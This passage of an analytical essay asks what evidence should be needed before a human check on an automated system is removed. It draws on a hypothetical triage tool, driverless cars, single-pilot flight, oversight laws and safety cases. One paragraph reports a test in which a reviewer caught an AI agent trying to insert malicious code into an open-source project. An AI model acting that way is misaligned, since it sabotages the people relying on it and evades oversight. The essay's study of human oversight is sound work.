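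Sampled review is closer to running the tool without the check, because the tool places most patients by itself and a nurse reviews only a random sample. If the nurse reviews one patient in ten, however, collecting 30,000 reviewed cases takes 300,000 patients, or about four years. The hospital can review more of the patients with chest pain and fewer of those with sprained ankles, and weight the results accordingly. Errors among unreviewed patients will still reach the queue, so sampled review makes sense only after the tool has done well in recorded comparisons.

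Another option is to check only the decisions that go against the person affected. A benefits office could let software approve claims by itself while an official confirms every refusal. A wrongful approval costs the office some money, whereas a wrongful refusal may leave a family with none, so *L* and the standard of proof are both lower for approvals. The office also gets direct evidence of how the software approves claims when nobody corrects it, but none about unsupervised refusals, which remain in the trap. At the triage desk, a nurse would check only the patients whom the tool sends to the waiting room. That is probably most of them, so the hospital would save less.

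Finally, the board can set conditions for restoring the check. Suppose it brings the nurse back if three severe errors occur within a block of 30,000 patients. A tool that makes a severe error once in 50,000 cases would trigger this rule in about 2% of blocks, and one that makes a severe error once in 5,000 would trigger it in about 94%. Restoring the nurse after any severe error would be more cautious, but at 73,000 patients a year even the better tool would trigger that rule in about three years out of four.

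A reliable way to restore the check also lowers the standard of proof for removing it, because a bad tool would do harm for months instead of years. If this cut *L* from 19 times *B* to 4 times *B*, the threshold would fall from 95% to 80%. This is the main argument for staged removal. A first stage justifies a lower standard if the board can stop it quickly, or if what the board learns is valuable enough to count as part of the benefit. Small size alone does not justify one, because covering fewer patients shrinks *B* along with *L*. But if each stage is compared only with the one before, with a margin of 4 per 100,000, four stages could all pass while severe errors tripled from 8 to 24.

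### Driverless cars

Makers of driverless cars faced the same difficulties. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The American fatality rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

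A harder test, showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers with an 80% chance of success if they really were, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. A non-inferiority test could need fewer miles if the cars were better. Kalra and Paddock also noted that the human death rate used for comparison was changing, having fallen from 1.73 in 1994. They described the industry's version of the evidence trap, in which trained operators nearly always sat behind the wheel and developers worked out afterwards what the car would have done if the operator had not taken over. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety in advance, and that pilot studies might be an essential step before widespread use.

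Companies introduced driverless cars in stages, and there is now a great deal of evidence on their safety. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

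These differences are much larger than the 20% in Kalra and Paddock's example, and so easier to detect. Under their formula, showing an 80% improvement takes about one sixty-fourth of the miles that a 20% improvement does, at least for outcomes common enough to count. The evidence for injuries is strong. Waymo raises its human benchmark for minor and serious injuries together because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, but the reduction would still be roughly 74% without that correction.

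Waymo's mileage does not yet show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. The company does not report fatal crashes separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. It has driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but that figure assumed no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The figure also rested on a national death rate that included motorways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

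The choice of comparison group seems to matter less than one might expect. Waymo's main benchmark covers all local drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. In an insurance study of 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. But an average can hide weaker results for some types of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

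The result is also limited in scope. Waymo pools every version of its software, because splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and its cities get hardly any snow. Its cars can ask a remote human agent for information in unusual situations. The data are therefore good evidence for removing the driver, but they would not justify removing the remote staff, because the cars had their help when the data were collected.

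### One pilot at the controls

Airliners crash so rarely that a count of this kind is hardly possible for pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed this proposal for the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They compared it with today's crew of two and tested for an "equivalent level of safety", in effect non-inferiority without a numerical margin. They used a survey of pilots, interviews with industry, existing research and two simulator experiments. For each task the second pilot performs, they asked what would replace it.

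Often they found no adequate replacement for what a second pilot does. A second pilot notices when a colleague becomes ill or confused, and no available instrument detects as broad a range of problems. In an older simulation of subtle cases, noticing took about 90 seconds on average. A second pilot also catches mistakes. In one simulated emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the error was discovered only after the resting pilot returned. In one of the experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo segment. A sleeping pilot cannot take over at once, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds to put on a mask.

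Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated", partly because the manufacturers had not provided details of the systems meant to support the lone pilot. Without those details, the researchers could not estimate how well the systems would work. The proposer had therefore not met its burden of production. The researchers did not need to show that solo cruising would cause accidents, and did not do so. European rules already let one pilot nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but the proposed solo segments would last two hours or more.

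The international pilots' federation IFALPA quoted the study's conclusion to a UN aviation assembly, but also questioned whether anyone could ever manage the new risks well enough. The study does not support a claim that strong, because its finding concerns the evidence and cockpits of 2025, and better evidence could overturn it.

*EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had already postponed its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030 before the final report came out. EASA now wants new cockpit technology to prove its benefit on normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. This is staged removal with the check still fully in place, and it should work well for some of the open questions. For example, an alarm for pilot incapacity can run alongside a human colleague, and researchers can compare which detects the problem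 first. But flights with two pilots awake cannot show how alert one pilot stays after two hours alone. To learn that, the agency would have to rely on simulators or eventually let a pilot fly alone for that long.

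## Whether the human check must also prove its worth

The researchers who assessed solo cruising for EASA could list what a second pilot contributes to a flight. Few hospitals could do the same for a triage nurse. If a hospital's board wants a triage tool to handle 30,000 cases without a severe error, a department head might fairly ask when anyone last tested the nurse. If nobody has, the board is demanding proof that the tool works while accepting the nurse's judgment without proof.

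### A survey of 41 oversight policies

Green (2022) made a similar complaint about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were policy guidance, and ten concerned two disputed American uses of risk scores, one in criminal justice and one in the screening of child neglect reports in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Green read each document for its main principle about the human role.

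Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress discretion, meaning that an official or judge must be free to depart from the algorithm's output. Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the person must understand how the algorithm works, weigh information besides its output, and have the competence and authority to disagree with it.

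Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. An agency can get round a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding a human signature. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, typically to detain defendants the tool would have released, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explaining the algorithm didn't reliably help either, since explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more.

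The evidence on judges is harder to interpret than the evidence on the police. A judge who detains more people than a scoring tool recommends may be making mistakes, or may put more weight on public safety than the tool's designers did, although the racial differences are harder to excuse.

The study also concludes that ineffective oversight does harm, because it makes a poor algorithm look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It still let judges consult the score in sentencing because they kept their discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if the court would not trust the score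 alone, it had little evidence that adding a judge made it trustworthy. Oversight also does harm by letting an agency blame the human overseer for the algorithm's mistakes.

### What an agency would have to prove

Green's remedy is a two-part burden of proof. Before an agency uses an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, it must justify the algorithm itself by showing that the use violates no fundamental right, that the decision is suited to an algorithm, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous tests. It must also justify the human role, with experiments showing that people can oversee this algorithm and that using it improves their decisions. The experiments would start with laypeople, who are quick and cheap to test, and then move to the officials who will do the work. The agency then publishes its case, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green would have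 everyone assume that the proposed oversight does not work until it is proven to.

An agency that fails Green's test may not use the algorithm at all, so the department head could not justify unsupervised use by telling the board that nobody has ever met that burden for the nurse. According to the study, the answer is "certainly not to simply remove human oversight". The presumption that oversight is ineffective is compatible with default oversight because it stops an agency from using a human check to justify a doubtful tool. Under both rules, the party that wants to rely on the tool has to produce the evidence.

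The proposal concerns algorithms that an agency has yet to adopt. If it were extended to a check already in place, the department head would have to make a new case for letting the tool work alone. Green allows that such a case could succeed. If an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, an agency may let the algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself, and too much human involvement could make the results worse. A report that the nurse performs badly does not show that the tool and the decision meet those conditions.

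The scheme's weakness is that when an agency can't justify the algorithm or the human role, people go on deciding alone without having to prove anything. In the earlier example, a nurse alone makes 30 severe errors in 100,000 patients, and the nurse and tool together make 8. A hospital that withdrew the tool because it had never properly studied the nurse would add 22 severe errors per 100,000 patients. The comparison should therefore include people deciding alone.

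### Experiments on people who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and to discount information that contradicts it. It can lead to an error of omission, as when a nurse overlooks a heart attack because an automated tool raised no alarm. It can also lead to an error of commission, as when the nurse sends a patient to the waiting room on the tool's advice despite a worrying heart trace. People can also reject correct advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

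Some people follow bad advice much more often than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with the general public. The public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, and the cadets 3.9%. But the cadets were no more likely than the public to follow correct advice, so whatever helped them resist errors did not make them better users of the system overall. The experiment measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission, which may well be the worst errors a triage nurse makes.

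In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions while extracting greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The researchers randomly assigned the conditions, and participants corrected the system less often when a correction took extra work. Attitudes to AI predicted participants' success better than demographic characteristics did. Those who viewed AI more favourably were less likely to correct it, according to the account of this experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

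*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 studies, of which nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. When researchers tested experts on tasks that resembled their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is a reason to doubt how far Green's conclusion applies to experienced triage nurses, but the nurses are still worth testing, because a tired expert with ten seconds per patient may behave more like an online worker than the survey suggests.

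The broadest evidence is in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance.

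These experiments used AI systems that are now several generations old. AI has since improved much faster than people have, so there are probably more tasks now where adding a person lowers average performance. The hypothetical hospital, whose nurse and tool together outperform either alone, is therefore luckier than most. But average performance is a poor measure of a check whose main value is preventing a few disasters. A reviewer who makes a hundred trivial decisions worse might still be worth keeping if they stop one grave error.

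The nurse's check can also introduce errors that offset the ones it catches. Suppose the nurse catches 12 of the tool's 20 severe errors but wrongly overrules it on 12 other patients who needed immediate treatment. The total would still be 20 severe errors. Those 12 harmful changes would be easy to overlook among 100,000 patients.

In a more recent study of American debt cases, AI improved human review. Courts often rule for the creditor by default in these cases because the debtor never responds, and someone has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their time by over 25%. They made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed and 48% fewer about the debtor's address. This is good evidence for giving reviewers such an assistant,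 but not for keeping the reviewers, because the study compared them with unaided people and not with the AI alone.

The best evidence that human reviewers catch a system's errors comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault caused the child welfare tool to display some wrong risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, found that call screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result as an exception. The screeners had information of their own, including what the caller had told them, which probably explains much of the difference from the London police, who had to judge a match the system had proposed.

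### Loss of skill

An automated system can also weaken the human check on it over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating part of a job makes the rest harder and causes the operator's skills to deteriorate. Organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than people, and then ask those same people to judge the machine's work.

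*Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) reports signs of deskilling among doctors at four Polish clinics. Before the clinics introduced an AI tool, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they performed without the tool was 22.4%. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

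If nurses lose skill in this way, a poor test result might mean that people are bad at triage, or only that these nurses are out of practice after three years of agreeing with the tool. Removing the check would end what practice they have left. The hospital could find out which explanation is right by having nurses triage without the tool for one shift a week and testing them again after a few months.

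### Whether the person can change the result

Some checks fail regardless of the person's attention or skill, because the process gives the person nothing to decide. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise with the theory of computation. It models the process as an "oracle machine", a program that can pause, send a question to an outside source, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers leave the program with different sets of possible results. If every answer leads to the same result, the person has no influence. The power to halt the process without a result does not count as a real query either.

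This yields three types of arrangement. In "trivial monitoring", the program makes no real queries, so the person can stop it or let it finish but cannot change its output. An example is a route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject. In "endpoint action", the program makes exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the result, as when the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. In "involved interaction", the program makes several real queries along the way, and each answer can affect what it does next, as when the driver helps choose the stops and road types while the route is being planned.

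In trivial monitoring, the program computes a function that does not depend on the person. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction in computer science, and involved interaction to a Turing reduction, which allows any number of questions. The border between the last two can be artificial. Twenty yes-or-no questions are formally equivalent to one choice from 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, but nobody can choose sensibly from a list that long.

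Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it has the greatest potential for safety and shows the person more of how the program reached its result. They argue that trivial monitoring is especially prone to fatigue, automation bias and a lack of courage to halt the process. They still consider the power to stop the process crucial for safety, and it may be all that is needed for a runaway machine.

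The triage nurse can change the urgency level, and so has endpoint action. But this classification covers only what the process permits, and a nurse who may change any level but never does produces the same queue as no nurse at all. If the software would ignore the nurse's answer, a board can use the formal test to reject the check as a sham without further study. If the nurse can change results, the board still has to find out whether the nurse uses that power well.

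How often a reviewer changes the system's outputs is a bad measure of the human check's worth, though some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if the reviewer agrees with the system too often. A nurse who changes one output in a hundred may not be checking carefully, or the tool may be right 99% of the time. A target for disagreement would also give the nurse a reason to overrule correct outputs.

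### "The check does not work, so it may go"

The department head's argument, spelled out, has four steps:

- The nurse catches few or none of the tool's errors.
- No affordable change would make the nurse catch more.
- The nurse serves no other purpose that is worth the cost.
- So the hospital loses nothing by letting the tool work alone.

The claim that the nurse catches nothing is hard to establish from ordinary records. In a sample of 10,000 patients, the tool would make about two severe errors. A nurse who normally catches 60% of them would miss both 16% of the time, so two misses are weak evidence that the nurse catches nothing. To be 95% confident that the nurse catches fewer than one severe error in ten, the board would need to see the nurse miss 29 in a row. At the tool's error rate, that would take about 145,000 patients, or two years.

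Testing nurses with planted errors is much quicker than waiting for real ones. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. A hospital could likewise show nurses invented cases in which the tool's output is wrong, perhaps in a simulator so that no real patient has to wait. With twenty-nine such cases, it could learn what would otherwise take two years to find out, provided the cases resemble the tool's real errors and the nurses can't tell they are fake.

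Even a weak human check can have some value. In Michigan, many fraud findings were wrong when a person had taken part, but a far larger share were wrong when no one had.

Experiments suggest several repairs worth trying. One is to have people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's, which can improve the joint result, according to evidence Green cites. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also points to slow, deliberate thinking and to helping users form accurate expectations of the system. Another possible repair is to make correcting the system as easy as confirming its output, since *Bias in the Loop* found that extra effort discourages corrections. That finding counts against the common practice of requiring a written reason only when someone overrules the system.

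None of these repairs is guaranteed to work. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging an AI system that is usually but not always right, and finds that it is hard to design help that is useful to them. Repairs also cost money. If a nurse has to assess every patient before seeing the tool's answer, the hospital loses most of the time the tool was supposed to save. The possibility of repair therefore doesn't justify keeping a failing check indefinitely. A board could allow six months for a repair and set in advance the share of planted errors that the nurses must catch.

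The nurse may also deter misconduct, which a count of corrections would not show. A manager under pressure to shorten waiting times might be tempted to make the tool rate fewer patients as urgent. If a nurse sees every output, the manager may never try, so the records will contain no attempt that the nurse caught. Deterrence is a good reason to have some kind of check, but not necessarily this one, because random audits might deter the manager at lower cost. Anyone who defends the nurse's check as a deterrent should at least be able to say whom it deters and how the nurse would notice the misconduct.

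Reviewers also sometimes stop misconduct by the AI system itself. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown*, describes an incident from UK AI Security Institute tests in which a human reviewer caught an AI agent trying to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

Other purposes, such as giving patients a hearing, need their own evidence. Proof that the nurse corrects no errors is irrelevant to a patient who wants to explain why the pain is worse than it looks. But the senior nurse can't justify a failed check just by naming another purpose for it, because a nurse who types for ten seconds without looking up doesn't give the patient a hearing either.

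Suppose the department head proves all of this, and the nurse turns out to change nothing and to serve no other purpose. Removing the nurse would then make nothing worse. The evidence trap also disappears, because the hospital's record with the nurse is the same as the tool's record alone. The hospital has reason to change the arrangement, and how it should do so depends on that record. If the record is good, the case for removing the nurse is strong. If it is bad, the hospital has been running an unsafe tool without effective supervision, and the board should fix the tool, stop using the tool or find a better check.

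It also follows that the hospital does not always need to test the nurse separately. If it can compare the tool alone with the nurse and tool together, the comparison already includes the nurse's contribution. With a useless nurse, the pair makes 20 severe errors instead of 8, which the tool alone can easily match. Measuring the nurse's own performance matters most when severe errors are too rare for a direct comparison, as they are in triage.

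However, keeping a human check that has failed its tests is not cautious. The check costs money and, as Green argues, reassures people who ought to be worried. A board that knew nobody was checking the tool would probably examine it more closely.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and its Article 14 concerns human oversight of "high-risk" systems. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers, meaning the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

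- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

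Chiodo and colleagues class oversight with only a stop button as trivial monitoring. The power to override or reverse an output goes further, so the Act requires more than a person who can shut the system down. But it mostly requires that oversight be possible. Article 14 does not oblige anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, and a provider can make nurses aware of automation bias without making them less prone to it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law's focus on providers, because the causes of the bias also lie in design and in the context of use. The hospital decides how many patients each nurse sees, and a developer's warning cannot make up for an impossible workload. A separate article does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

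Article 14 does not yet apply. According to *AI Act*, a guide by the European Parliament's research service, the rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, covered in Annex I, will apply from 2 August 2028. In 2026 the EU postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year, partly because the technical standards were late, and most of those standards were still unfinished in October.

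Once the article applies, a department head will not be able to avoid it by proving that the nurse's check is useless. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the hospital may be able to replace the nurse at the desk with a nurse who watches the queue. A failed check would be a reason to change the form of oversight, because the law requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*.

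### Mere presence in UK law

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has come closer to asking whether the person makes a difference. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee says the reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

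The report's recommendations are not binding. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government's two-month deadline to respond passed without any commitments. But the finding is relevant to the UK's new data protection rules, which leave the phrase "meaningful human involvement" undefined. If regulators or courts read the phrase as the committee does, an English hospital whose nurse merely confirms the tool's outputs is already making solely automated decisions with health data, and needs a legal basis for them. A department head who proves to the board that the nurse changes nothing would then also be giving evidence that the hospital has been breaking the law.

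## Safety cases and the duty to argue that a system is safe enough

The department head could bring the hospital's board 30,000 clean cases, a test of the nurses with planted errors and a plan for restoring the nurse's check if it were dropped. The board might still not know whether these justify dropping it, so somebody has to argue that they do. In British nuclear power, offshore oil and several other industries, the operator must do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

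A safety case puts both the burden of production and the burden of persuasion on the operator. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe unless someone argues convincingly that it is safe. A regulator can therefore reject a case for leaving something out, even if they have found no fault in the system. For example, if the department head's case doesn't cover what happens when the tool crashes at night, the board can reject it without showing that a crash would hurt anyone.

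### From rules to arguments

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea of safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction there to 1965.

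These industries already had plenty of safety rules, but according to *Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011), they had not considered safety systematically and thoroughly in a way they could communicate to a regulator. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator decides what the operator must do and the operator shows that it has done it, so nobody has to ask whether the rule suits the particular plant. *Moving From SMS to Safety Case* (Zotov, 2021) describes an installation where a regulation required a system for drenching a wide area with sea water in a fire. Corrosion kept blocking the nozzles, and though staff cleared them at each inspection, others had clogged by the next. Much of the area could not sustain a fire anyway. The company could have protected the few places that needed it with larger nozzles that would not have clogged, but the regulation did not let it choose.

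After Piper Alpha, a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen recommended safety cases for offshore installations, and regulations followed in 1992. According to *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Cullen recommended using safety cases alongside fixed rules. Wilkinson helped develop the offshore regime as a British regulator. The hospital could also use both, with a rule that every infant sees a nurse, which is easier to check than an argument, and a safety case from the department head for the other patients.

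### Section 40 and what was reasonably practicable

An operator normally presents a safety case before it starts work. British law also places a burden of proof on employers in court, often after someone has been hurt. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 40* (1974), an employer accused of breaking that duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Hansard (1975), the record of Parliament, shows that a member asked the government to move this burden to the prosecution. The minister refused, arguing that such defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their duty.

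The leading case concerns David Davies, who ran a plant hire firm. An employee reversing a digger with poor rear visibility crushed a subcontractor against a truck. The jury convicted Davies, who appealed on the burden of proof. In 2002 the Court of Appeal upheld placing this burden on the defendant, while accepting that a jury might then convict someone despite a reasonable doubt. The burden shifts only after the prosecution proves that the defendant owed a duty and exposed someone to a risk, and the defendant has to meet only the civil standard. The law firm CMS, in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*, quotes one of the court's main reasons, that the defendant is "the only person who really knows" what he did to avoid the risk.

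A nursing home company and its director challenged this reasoning in the Court of Appeal in *AH Ltd & Anor, R. v* (2021). A resident had died of burns after scalding water ran into her bath, and prosecutors alleged that the valve meant to limit the temperature was defective and of the wrong type. The defence argued that investigators now have ample powers to find out the facts, and that both sides bring expert witnesses. It added that the director could go to prison for up to two years even if the jury was unsure of his guilt. The last point seems the strongest, because the court in *Davies* had relied partly on the defendant not facing prison. But the House of Lords had approved *Davies* after Parliament introduced prison sentences, so the Court of Appeal considered itself bound and refused permission to appeal. That settles the law, though the court had little need to answer the argument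 about investigators and experts.

Suppose a British hospital dropped its triage nurse, a patient died, and a prosecutor proved that the hospital had exposed patients to a risk. The hospital would then have to show that keeping the nurse was not reasonably practicable. Since it had a nurse the year before, it could hardly claim this was impossible, so it would have to argue about cost. British regulators expect operators to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If dropping the nurse saves $200,000 a year and causes $150,000 of expected harm, a board that weighed the two equally would drop the nurse. Under ALARP, the hospital would have to keep the nurse, because $200,000 is not grossly disproportionate to $150,000 of harm.

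### A safety case for dropping the nurse

Hawkins builds a small safety case for an insulin pump. Its top claim is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". The case defines those words, lists the known hazards (low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection) and makes a separate claim about each.

The department head can do the same for triage. The top claim might be that, for the next 12 months, the current version of the tool can safely place adults with common complaints in the queue without a nurse's confirmation. The argument is that the department has identified and controlled every danger the nurse guards against.

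| What could go wrong | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool sends someone who needs immediate treatment to the waiting room | This happens to fewer than one patient in 10,000 | Doctors found no severe error in 30,000 recorded comparisons of the tool with a nurse | Next year's patients and software will resemble those in the comparison |
| A patient gets worse while waiting | Staff notice as quickly as they do now | Timed drills with actors, by day and by night | Someone walks round the waiting room every 15 minutes |
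| The tool stops working | Nurses take over within five minutes | Unannounced shutdown tests | Every shift includes two nurses with recent triage practice |

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. Hawkins distinguishes rebutting a claim from undercutting it. The senior nurse would rebut the claim in the top row with records from another hospital where the same version of the tool sent several patients with heart attacks to the waiting room. To undercut the claim, the nurse would have to show that the evidence doesn't support it, though it might still be true. An objector can therefore undercut a claim without proving that the tool is dangerous.

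### Attacking the weakest step

The top row looks like the strongest part of the case because it covers 30,000 patients, but its value depends on who collected the tool's information. Suppose nurses did. They took each patient's blood pressure, asked anyone who complained of indigestion whether the pain spread to the arm, and typed in the answer. If patients are going to enter their own symptoms on a screen once the nurse has gone, the tool will often have worse information than it had in any of the 30,000 cases. The board would then know little about the arrangement it is voting on, even if the doctors judged every case correctly.

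Hawkins lists five ways to deal with a challenge. The department head could try to rebut this one by having a few thousand patients type in their symptoms before they see the nurse, and checking how often the tool's answer changes. The department head could also change the proposal so that a healthcare assistant takes the measurements and asks a fixed set of questions. A "confidence argument", which gives reasons to trust a piece of evidence, would not help much here because nobody doubts the doctors. An "operational argument" would use training records and audits to show that people will use the tool as the case assumes. Finally, the hospital could monitor how often patients leave questions blank, but monitoring alone seems too weak because it would detect the problem only after patients were exposed to it. Adding the healthcare assistant is probably the best answer, but the salary comes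 out of the savings, so the board should reconsider whether the proposal is still worthwhile.

The list of dangers can also be challenged as incomplete. In the pump example, Hawkins finds that the list omits allergic reactions to the pump's materials. A triage nurse may notice that a patient has a contagious rash, or seems afraid of the person who brought them in. Neither appears in the table, and counting the tool's severe errors would not reveal the omission. The department head should ask the nurses what else they do at the desk, and preferably also watch them for a few shifts.

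### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) recalls that fuel had leaked onto hot pipes in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a safety case, on which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000.

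*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the official inquiry, found that this safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers, and that the aircraft would not have been lost if the case had been prepared with proper care. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the inquiry's explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The operator was required to prove that the aircraft was safe, but the people who wrote the safety case began by presuming it. A hospital could easily make the same mistake about a tool that has run for years beside a nurse.

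The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks the problem goes beyond one bad document. She examined safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, when many people were recommending them to the United States. She summarised the objections in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, that reviewers share this confirmation bias, and that regulators can't be experts in every argument a company might invent. She also reported that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape the rigorous hazard analysis that existing rules required.

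Reviewing safety cases also takes a lot of people. According to Leveson, Norway had about 100 highly trained staff for 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A hospital board that meets once a month has a capacity for review closer to that of the United States, which is another reason to exempt minor tools.

It is hard to establish whether safety cases reduce accidents, so for now the argument for them rests mostly on the reasoning behind them. Leveson noted that civil aviation has one of the best safety records and relies on prescriptive rules. Wilkinson replied to the 2011 paper that its claim of much higher accident rates in offshore oil had no source, and that published North Sea data did not support it. But Wilkinson agreed that rigorous studies are scarce, since major accidents are rare and have many causes. The best study Wilkinson could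 cite was a 2003 literature review of perceived benefits. It found good support for the view that safety cases help companies identify and control hazards, and some companies had never before examined their operations in such a structured way. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, accept that confirmation bias is a credible objection.

### Making the author face objections

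Wilkinson's main answer to confirmation bias is a regulator who challenges the case rigorously. This is sensible, but the Nimrod case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Besides independence, a reviewer needs enough expertise to find a flaw and enough authority to stop the project. On the same mailing list as Leveson, the York researcher Andrew Rae proposed experiments to find out which errors reviewers miss, and whether they do worse after being primed to believe a system is safe. A hospital could run a small version by planting a few flaws in an old safety case and checking whether its reviewers find them.

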